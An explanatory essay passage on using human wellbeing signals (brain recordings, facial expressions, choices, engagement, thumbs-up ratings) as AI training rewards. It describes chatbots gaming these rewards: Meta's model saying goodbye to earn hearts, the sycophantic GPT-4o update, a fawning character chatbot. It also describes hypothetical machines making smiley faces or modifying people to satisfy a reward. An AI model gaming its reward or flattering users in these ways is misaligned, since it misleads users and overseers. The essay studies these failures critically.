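Brain signals might show more directly what a person thinks of an action. Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp, can detect error-related potentials, the characteristic responses that appear when someone notices a mistake or an unexpected result. *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots* (2017) mentions attempts to use these responses in reinforcement learning.

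*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) describes a recent version, in which a simulated robot arm had to carry an object past obstacles. A decoder uses brain signals to estimate the probability p that a person would see the arm's last action as a mistake. The arm's reward is its ordinary task reward plus α × (0.5 − p), so an action that probably looks wrong lowers the reward, and α sets how much the brain signal counts.

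| Weight on the brain signal (α) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |

The spread around each of these averages is about 0.3 to 0.45, so the differences between them are less impressive than they look. At α = 0.5 the arm had the fewest collisions but also the fewest successes, and Kim and colleagues think it had become too cautious, much as the car did. The recordings came from an existing dataset of twelve people watching a robot, so nobody was watching the simulated arm as it learned.

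Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a headband that shines infrared light through the forehead to track blood flow in the front of the brain. The signal lags events by five to seven seconds. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people while they watched or controlled a robot arm and two simple games. They used classifiers to predict from the signal how well the robot or game character was performing. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 67% with two levels of performance and 46% with three. Fine-tuning on a little data from the person being tested improved both scores, which suggests that the signal differs considerably between people.

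Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, then used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot to pick up a cube and put it down elsewhere. Adding the brain signal to the reward made little or no difference, but the robot learned faster when they added it to the Q-value, the robot's running estimate of the total reward an action will lead to. The gain shrank when they corrupted the classifier's output, so the brain signal probably caused it.

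None of this work measures whether anyone is happy. The labels in the fNIRS work mark whether the robot's action was close to the best available, and Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the person watching may have judged it differently. Even someone who correctly noticed a mistake could be amused by it rather than unhappy.

### How much a face reveals

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews more than 1,000 published findings and challenges the common assumption that one can readily infer people's emotions from their facial movements. The review found that typical studies fail to capture how differently people convey and interpret emotions in real life, according to the Association for Psychological Science (*Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*).

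Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist who led the review, said in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%, and Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives 35%. On any of these figures, a system that detects anger only from scowls would miss most of it.

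It may also see a lot of anger that isn't there. Suppose Ana is angry 5% of the time and scowls in 30% of those moments. Suppose she also scowls 5% of the rest of the time, because she is concentrating or the light is bright. The chance that a scowl means anger is

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.24.

About three scowls in four are then false alarms, even if the software recognises every scowl perfectly.

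The evidence for using smiles is somewhat stronger. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency and distinctness. That is encouraging for a reward based on happiness, but actors pose to communicate. Viewers also judged the same faces differently when they knew the scenario, and a classifier given only a face lacks that information.

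Psychologists still disagree about how universal facial expressions are. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts the classic evidence for universality, in which members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea showed how they would look if, say, their child had died, and Americans recognised the emotions with high accuracy. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* cites later research in which people in 27 countries largely agreed about six expressions. But *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal perception. Its explanation is that people learn from their culture what facial movements mean.

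According to *When You're Smiling*, defenders of universality believe that each emotion has a typical expression, and that people depart from it because they follow social rules, hide their feelings or belong to a particular culture. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, call the debate unresolved and argue that researchers should study whole bodies moving in context, because "not everything is in the face".

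This dispute matters more to psychologists than to someone designing a reward. If a bored shop assistant smiles politely, the smile produces an undeserved reward whether or not boredom has a universal expression. The designer needs to know how often the score agrees with what the system's users say they feel in the setting where they will use it, which can't be inferred from high agreement on posed photographs.

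### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act (2024) has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites doubts about the science, partly because expressions vary across cultures, across situations and within one person. It also mentions the imbalance of power between employers and staff.

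The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, which includes faces, voices and pulses but not questionnaire answers. A European employer can't train an office assistant on employees' smiles. The tutoring system that used children's faces as its reward would probably be illegal in a European school today. Outside work and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings extra obligations.

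### Smiling figures and altered people

Better sensors and more data might produce a classifier that reads happiness as well as a close friend can. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to base the values of highly intelligent machines on such a classifier. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he rejected the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's idea of governing robots by laws, because laws are ambiguous and a clever machine would look for loopholes. He proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, whose rewards would rise when people were happy and fall when they were unhappy. These machines would also learn to predict future happiness, so they would not have to pursue only immediate happiness.

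Hibbard warned against maximising average happiness, which could reward a machine for the deaths of unhappy people. But he wrote in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* that recognising happiness "should not be difficult" even for relatively simple machines.

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a trained network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human. If it did, a sufficiently powerful machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, earning a reward for each.

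In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that by the time people can build a superintelligence, they could also build a classifier more accurate than a human, which would not mistake a molecule for a face. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) also argues that Yudkowsky contradicts himself by describing a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley from a person.

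In an email reply, Yudkowsky (2006) denied that intelligence would help. He argued that the machine doesn't inspect its reward code and reject it if it seems foolish, because "the AI *is* the code". While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody can label them as wrong. Once it can make them, its designers' frowns count for little against an enormous number of smileys.

As Yudkowsky explains in *Magical Categories*, labelled examples never settle how a classifier should treat things unlike them. He illustrates this with a story, which he says may not be true, about a network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. Suppose three yes-or-no features describe every picture: whether it has an upturned mouth, whether it shows skin and whether it is life-sized. There are then 8 kinds of picture and 2⁸ = 256 ways to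 divide them into smiles and everything else. If the training data label 5 of the 8 kinds, 2³ = 8 of those divisions fit every label but disagree about the other three kinds. A molecule-sized smiley face could be one of those three. With real images, the number of possible divisions is far larger.

Hibbard's reply partly answers the smiley example. Anyone who knows the objection can add correctly labelled smileys to the training pictures, although other untested cases will remain. His charge of contradiction is weaker, because a machine could distinguish molecules from people when planning and still make the molecules if the separate classifier that supplies its reward labels them as happy.

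Hibbard also pointed to a 2004 redesign in which the classifier keeps learning from the agreement of the people it recognises. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, arguing in *Magical Categories* that the machine would mass-produce things that resemble people agreeing with it.

The same essay raises a separate objection that applies even if Hibbard has a perfect definition of a smile. A machine using that definition would appear to work as long as it could get smiles only by pleasing people. With more power, it could wire their faces into permanent smiles. The classifier would still correctly identify human smiles, but those smiles would no longer indicate happiness.

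By 2012 Hibbard had changed his proposal from rewarding happy expressions to rewarding "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he conceded that a machine would maximise this reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general point to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. He still rejected the argument about smileys and now called it moot.

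The smiley objection assumes that the classifier misjudges things absent from its training and that the machine can make those things, so a better classifier weakens the objection. The error Hibbard admitted remains even if the classifier is always right, because the modified people might really be satisfied. This problem can arise when the machine can change people and its reward doesn't penalise doing so. It is a danger with any measure of wellbeing.

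## Inferring wellbeing from what people choose and use

Ana's app can also use the record of what she does as a signal, without asking her questions or using a camera. She books the boat on Tuesdays, ignores the film suggestions and opens the app's feed of rowing videos most evenings. Most digital products already log such behaviour, so an engineer can turn it into rewards with little extra work. But the engineer has to assume that people mostly choose and use what is good for them.

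### From a choice to a score

Economists infer what people prefer from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. If Ana could watch a film but books the boat, they conclude that she prefers rowing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains the mathematical basis for this. If a person's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, numbers called utilities can represent them, and she chooses as if she were maximising those numbers. This approach measures decision utility.

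Real people don't always pick the same option, so most models allow for some randomness. In the commonest one, the probability of choosing an option c is

P(c) = e^(βU(c)) / (the sum of e^(βU) over all the options)

where U is utility and β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high β she always takes the best. The reward model described earlier uses this rule with two options and β = 1. Suppose Ana spends 60% of her free evenings rowing, 30% watching films and 10% having an early night. With β = 1, rowing is ln(60/30) = 0.69 points above a film, and a film is ln(30/10) = 1.10 points above an early night.

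That calculation goes wrong when people plan ahead. Ana may go to bed at nine on a Friday because she has a race on Saturday, not because she enjoys it. Inverse reinforcement learning deals with this by inferring a reward function from a whole sequence of actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the problem formally. A typical method starts with a guess at the person's rewards, works out how someone with those rewards would behave, and adjusts the guess until the predictions match the recorded actions.

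Economists had for years been fitting much the same model as machine learning researchers to people's decisions, for example to learn what workers value from the job offers they accept. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models are equivalent under standard assumptions. Economists attribute inconsistency in a person's choices to temporary influences that nobody recorded, while machine learning researchers treat it as randomness, but both models predict the same behaviour.

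Recommender systems, which select the posts or videos a person sees, usually rely on a cruder signal, engagement, which includes clicks, viewing time, return visits and other signs of use. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would reply or linger for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). A designer can combine such predictions by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. If any reply, furious or grateful, has a weight of 10 and a long stay has a weight of 5, a post with a 4% chance of a reply and a 20% chance of a long stay scores 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4.

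### What a choice record leaves open

Utilities inferred from choices, like a reward model's scores, have no fixed zero, so Ana's choices can't show whether her evenings are good or merely the least bad available. The unit isn't fixed either, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves each choice probability unchanged. Someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can therefore make the same choices as someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully.

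In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic because it doesn't change which option a person prefers. That is true for predicting one person's choices, but the zero point matters when rewards accumulate, as in the companion chatbot example. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that the missing unit also matters when adding up several people's rewards.

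Choices also reveal surprisingly little about how each moment feels, even if the person plans perfectly and the engineer knows her discount factor. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that one can assign any value V to each state a person might be in and still find rewards that fit her behaviour. With β = 1 and actions that have certain results, those rewards are

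r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′)

where π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. Suppose Ana decides every minute whether to have the video feed open. When it is closed, she opens it 10% of the time. When it is open, she keeps it open 80% of the time. Let γ be 0.9 and let the closed state have a value of 0. The table gives her rewards for two possible values of the open state.

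| Action | Reward if V(open) = 10 | Reward if V(open) = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the feed closed | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Open it | −11.3 | 6.7 |
| Keep it open | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Close it | 8.4 | −11.6 |

In the middle column, Ana has to force herself to open the feed, mildly enjoys each minute and is very pleased when she closes it. In the right-hand column, she gets a thrill from opening it, dislikes each minute and finds it painful to stop. Both sets of rewards predict the same behaviour. They also give the same discounted total for any complete visit, so they differ only in how the reward is spread over the visit. But a system inferring how Ana feels while she watches would have to rely on an arbitrary assumption even to decide whether she enjoys or dislikes it.

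Watching her in different circumstances can narrow this down. For instance, the app could sometimes close the feed after ten minutes and record whether she still opens it. Under certain conditions, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

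Observing someone in more environments doesn't reveal what she wants if nobody knows how rational she is. Armstrong and Mindermann divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns her rewards into actions, including all her biases. They show that any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The same actions could come from someone who wants exactly what she does, someone who wants the opposite and always chooses what she wants least, or someone who wants nothing and acts entirely from habit.

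Scientists usually reject silly explanations like these by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here because each of the three needs little more than a description of what Ana does, while a realistic account of her desires and weaknesses is more complicated. Even the realistic account is about as complex as one that reverses all her rewards and has her plan to minimise them, which fits the same behaviour.

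The engineer therefore has to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. People often agree about when someone is acting against their own interests, so they presumably share some assumptions that the engineer could use. One may be that people who say they regret something usually do regret it.

Most methods assume that people are rational apart from random slips. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that real mistakes are systematic. For example, most methods assume that a person discounts the future at a constant rate, but behavioural research suggests that people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. If Ana means to sleep at eleven but watches videos until midnight, a method that ignores this impatience will infer that she values the videos more than the sleep. Skalse and Abate cite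 experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them. But *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that several reward functions can still fit a person's behaviour even when the model includes the right kind of impatience.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

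*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The paper's model applies this to a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only how much they use it.

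The model gives each user two selves. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform. It gets an average value v from each item while it still wants more, and after each item it wants another with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. The impulsive self takes no account of any of this. After each item it reaches for the next one with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness", and the reflective self can leave only when the impulsive self lets go. On average,

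items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the reflective self wanted and the second covers the extra items. Here are two versions of Ana with her rowing videos, both with v = 4 and W = 1.

| | Enjoys it | Cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of wanting another video (q) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness (p) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
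| Videos she wanted | 5 | 2 |
| Extra videos | 1 | 4 |
| **Videos per visit** | **6** | **6** |
| **Benefit per visit** | **14** | **2** |

Swapping p and q leaves the probability of every visit length unchanged, not just the average, so even a perfect log of how many videos Ana watches per visit wouldn't show which case is true. Her return visits wouldn't show this either, because her reflective self comes back whenever it expects some benefit, and the expected benefit is above zero in both cases (14 and 2).

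Now suppose Ana can't stop, and the app learns to find even more compelling videos. As p rises from 0.8 to 6/7, her average visit grows from 6 videos to 8 and her benefit shrinks from 2 to zero. If p rises any further, she stops visiting, so her use peaks when the app does her no good. An engineer who tracked only use would see steady improvement until she suddenly left.

More use can still mean more benefit. If none of the app's videos were moreish, and the app found ones that Ana valued more and wanted more of, she would stay longer and be better off. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising use comes close to maximising benefit when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value. If some items are more valuable than others, use can be a poor measure of benefit even when people have perfect self-control. Ana might spend longer on a ten-part series about blade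 angles than on a two-minute explanation that would have taught her as much.

The model counts only the reflective self's benefit, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that they take this self's preferences to be the person's real ones. A hedonist might disagree, since some of the extra videos may be fun, which would reduce or even cancel the loss. But the hedonist can't infer that fun from viewing time alone, because people can want to watch videos they don't enjoy.

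### What Twitter's users wanted to see

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement matches what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it and rated how it made them feel.

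Participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological timeline. An engineer who measured benefit by time spent would have wrongly favored the algorithm's selection of political tweets.

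The tweets the algorithm selected made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, but also happier, by 0.12. Among political tweets, the algorithm amplified anger far more than any other emotion. Engagement can therefore rise with strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant, so it is a poor guide to which kind people feel.

Milli and colleagues also reranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by the answers people had given. The ten best-rated tweets contained less anger and hostility between political camps. But the reduction came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Using hostility to break ties between equally rated tweets avoided much of this problem.

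The differences in stated preference are small, and participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit captured single moments, so it can't show whether people would have been better off after a month of the alternative. But it compared the two selections for the same people, which rules out the explanation that angry people follow angry accounts.

### Liking an AI and wanting it

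A month is long enough for enjoyment and craving to diverge. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials that looked for this in British adults. The researchers altered an AI model with a steering vector, a pattern added to the model's internal activity that changes one trait by a chosen amount. They made five versions, from cold and formal to openly eager for a relationship. In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

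In the first session of the month-long trial, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Each week, people became sadder about their conversations being over, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also left people 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

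Despite this, relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small benefit or harm over the month. People felt better immediately after talking to the warmer versions, but this effect faded over the weeks.

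Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23.0% came to want the AI more while liking it less. Wanting rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%, so about 28% would be in this group if the two were unrelated. The actual share was lower because liking and wanting usually moved together. The randomised comparison provides better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more ended up wanting the AI more and liking it less. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, there was one more for every 11 people.

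"Wanting" here mostly means sadness about the conversations ending, and much of its rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. The researchers also set the schedule, so the trial doesn't show that attached people would have used the AI more. But it suggests a reason they might. If they did, an engineer who rewarded return visits would be rewarding attachment without any gain in wellbeing. Rewarding first impressions wouldn't solve the problem, since the relationship-seeking versions had their largest advantage in the first session.

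### The case for using behaviour

Behaviour is useful evidence of wellbeing because it is plentiful and reflects feelings to some extent. Kleinberg and colleagues note that platforms collect orders of magnitude more data on use than they get from surveys. Kaiser and Oswald found that people who are dissatisfied with a job or a partner are more likely to leave.

Some behaviour is hard to fake because it takes money, time or effort. Ana pays club fees and gets up at five to row, which she is unlikely to do just to mislead an app. Kirk and colleagues applied this idea by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI at the end of the study. The 44% who did so had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who did not (65.6 points against 35.9). Their choice to spend the time supported their answers as evidence of attachment, but not as evidence that the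 conversations benefited them. A click takes almost no effort, so it is weaker evidence even of wanting.

The moral argument for measuring wellbeing by behaviour is that it respects people's own choices. An engineer who overrides Ana's bookings on the basis of a wellbeing score is claiming to know her interests better than she does. That is a good reason to take her bookings seriously, but less of a reason to defer to what she watches after midnight, especially if she keeps dismissing a time limit she set, since the limit is also her choice. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self controls the decision to visit but not every decision to stay, which suggests giving more weight to deliberate actions such as subscribing, cancelling or setting a limit. The Twitter audit is consistent with this, since people had deliberately chosen the accounts in their chronological timelines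 and preferred the political tweets they found there.

A few survey answers can make the rest of the log more useful. Suppose that after a random sample of visits, the app asks Ana how worthwhile the visit was. If she enjoys the videos, her average benefit in the model is about 6 after a three-video visit and 24 after a ten-video visit. If she can't stop watching, it is about 4 after the shorter visit and 0.3 after the longer one. Ratings that rise with the length of the visit would support using viewing time as a reward for Ana, while falling ratings would be a reason to stop using it.

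## Learning from ratings and other reactions

Most chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each reply. A user who taps one is deliberately giving an opinion, unlike someone who just watches another video. Ratings arrive within seconds and cost the company almost nothing to collect, so they seem to give engineers the signal they need between surveys, and companies do train on them.

### From a heart to a changed model

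*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process at Meta, whose chatbot lets people press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. Everyone could be reacting to one message in a thousand, or 2% of users could be reacting to one in twenty while the rest never do. In the second case, training would fit the chatbot to the tastes of that 2%. Hearts are also more common in some kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI or getting help with personal writing, and people often give one as they say goodbye.

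The researchers assembled a million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart. They labelled the rest 0, so a reply that delighted someone who never gives hearts counted the same as a reply that annoyed her. They then trained a classifier to estimate p, the probability of a heart, from the reply and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. Training reduces the error

−[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)]

where s is 1 if the reply got a heart and 0 if it didn't. If the classifier estimates 10%, the error is 2.30 when a heart arrives and 0.11 when it doesn't. On later conversations, the classifier gave a reply with a heart a higher score than a reply without one in about 85% of random pairs.

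The predicted heart then became one of three rewards. The researchers modelled the other two, helpfulness and safety, on the judgements of expert annotators. For each prompt the chatbot wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts varied. Meta compared the versions in an A/B test, giving each one to randomly chosen users.

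| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues report a loss of helpfulness of up to 16%, but a score learned from comparisons has no natural zero, so that percentage means little. Under the usual formula, a score gap of 0.25 means annotators would pick the original model's reply about 56% of the time.

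The trained versions mainly became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often, because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart. People give hearts at the end of conversations they enjoyed, but ending a conversation early doesn't make it enjoyable. One high-scoring reply answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

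### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, so it agreed with people and flattered them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also used fresher training data and changed how the model handled memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

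OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to make the model sycophantic. It believed that they had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI reports no test that removed the thumbs reward alone, so the case doesn't show how much that reward contributed.

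A new reward can change which reply wins even if its weight is smaller than the primary reward's. Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that she wants to leave her rowing club after an argument with Ben. A frank reply scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on the new one, predicted thumbs-up ratings. A reply that applauds her decision scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 for the primary reward and 0.2 for the new one, the frank reply wins by 0.84 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the applauding reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

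OpenAI's review before the launch didn't stop the update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. A/B tests suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

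The A/B tests had the same weakness as the new reward. They compared versions partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not it helps anyone. The testers' impressions were more informative because they didn't depend on those ratings.

### Four biases in a thumbs-up

Meta ran into similar problems with chatbots that play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. Meta's goal was engagement rather than wellbeing, but the biases it found in ratings matter for either goal. The main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' comparisons of replies. Meta also trained classifiers to predict users' reactions, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten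 minutes.

In a small study, the predictions of thumbs-up and continuation correlated highly with the preference model's scores. They also gave similar results when the researchers compared versions of the chatbot. Nie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that such predictions were unsuitable for direct optimisation by reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

- Delayed feedback: users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer instead. If Ana asks for a training plan, the classifier will favour a long plan over a question about her bad shoulder.
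- Ending bias: users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- Uneven ratios between uses: the balance of positive and negative labels differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. The classifier can predict many ratings by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
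- Confounding context: a user who was already pleased is more likely to approve of the next reply, so the classifier relies too much on her earlier mood.

Nie and colleagues trained the model on single replies to fixed conversations, so the candidate replies in each conversation had the same history. A classifier that relies on this history to recognise the user's mood or what the model is being used for therefore provides little information about which reply is better.

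This weakens a reassuring result from Han and colleagues. They took pairs of replies in which people had preferred one, randomly kept one reply from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these separate labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better reply than one trained on the full pairs. But because they chose which reply to keep at random, every kind of prompt was equally likely to have a good or a bad label, which isn't true of real ratings. The model therefore couldn't use the topic to predict the label.

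Version 12 of the character chatbot shows how a reward model's scores can rise without the product improving. On user traffic, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal traffic, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, engagement breadth (how regularly people used the chatbot) rose by only 0.05%, and engagement depth (how much they used it) fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They don't attribute the failure to predicted thumbs specifically. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and try to keep the rates below 65%.

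Because of the biases and the failure of version 12, Nie and colleagues use the predicted reactions only as additional scores to help rank candidate replies. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring rule picks the best, and the model learns to imitate it if its score is high enough. This limits the influence of a bad score. If 5% of the model's replies are fawning, a set of four will include at least one fawning reply 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of the time. Even if the scorer picks a fawning reply whenever there is one, only 19% of the training examples will be fawning.

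Ranking becomes riskier if the engineer repeatedly trains the model on its own selected replies. In the same example, if the model imitated those replies perfectly, the share of fawning replies would reach 56% after a second round and 96% after a third. Han and colleagues repeatedly picked the best of four replies, and their chatbot still learned to say "bye". Ranking is safer if the engineer repeats it rarely and lets other scores outweigh the thumbs ratings.

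### When people prefer flattery

If people sincerely give higher ratings to replies that are bad for them, better classifiers won't solve the problem. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They first found that 11 language models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models also endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The Decoder describes one post from the study, by someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

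Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on scales from 1 to 7.

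| | Imagined dispute, varying the reply's style (804 people) | Imagined dispute, varying its stated source (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

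People also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. A warmer or more neutral style made no detectable difference to people's willingness to repair the relationship, and neither did telling them that the reply came from a human rather than an AI. Making the chatbot sound less friendly therefore won't remove the effect alone.

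The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The results therefore compare endorsement with criticism, but don't show how either compares with no advice. In the live chats, some participants may have been right about their conflict, so being less willing to apologise wasn't necessarily bad for them. The evidence of "dependence" is that people said they intended to return, which they may not do. Even with these limits, training on the ratings would favour the wrong reply in the imagined disputes. Outside readers had found the person at fault, yet the reply that made people less willing to put things right got the higher quality rating.

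In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

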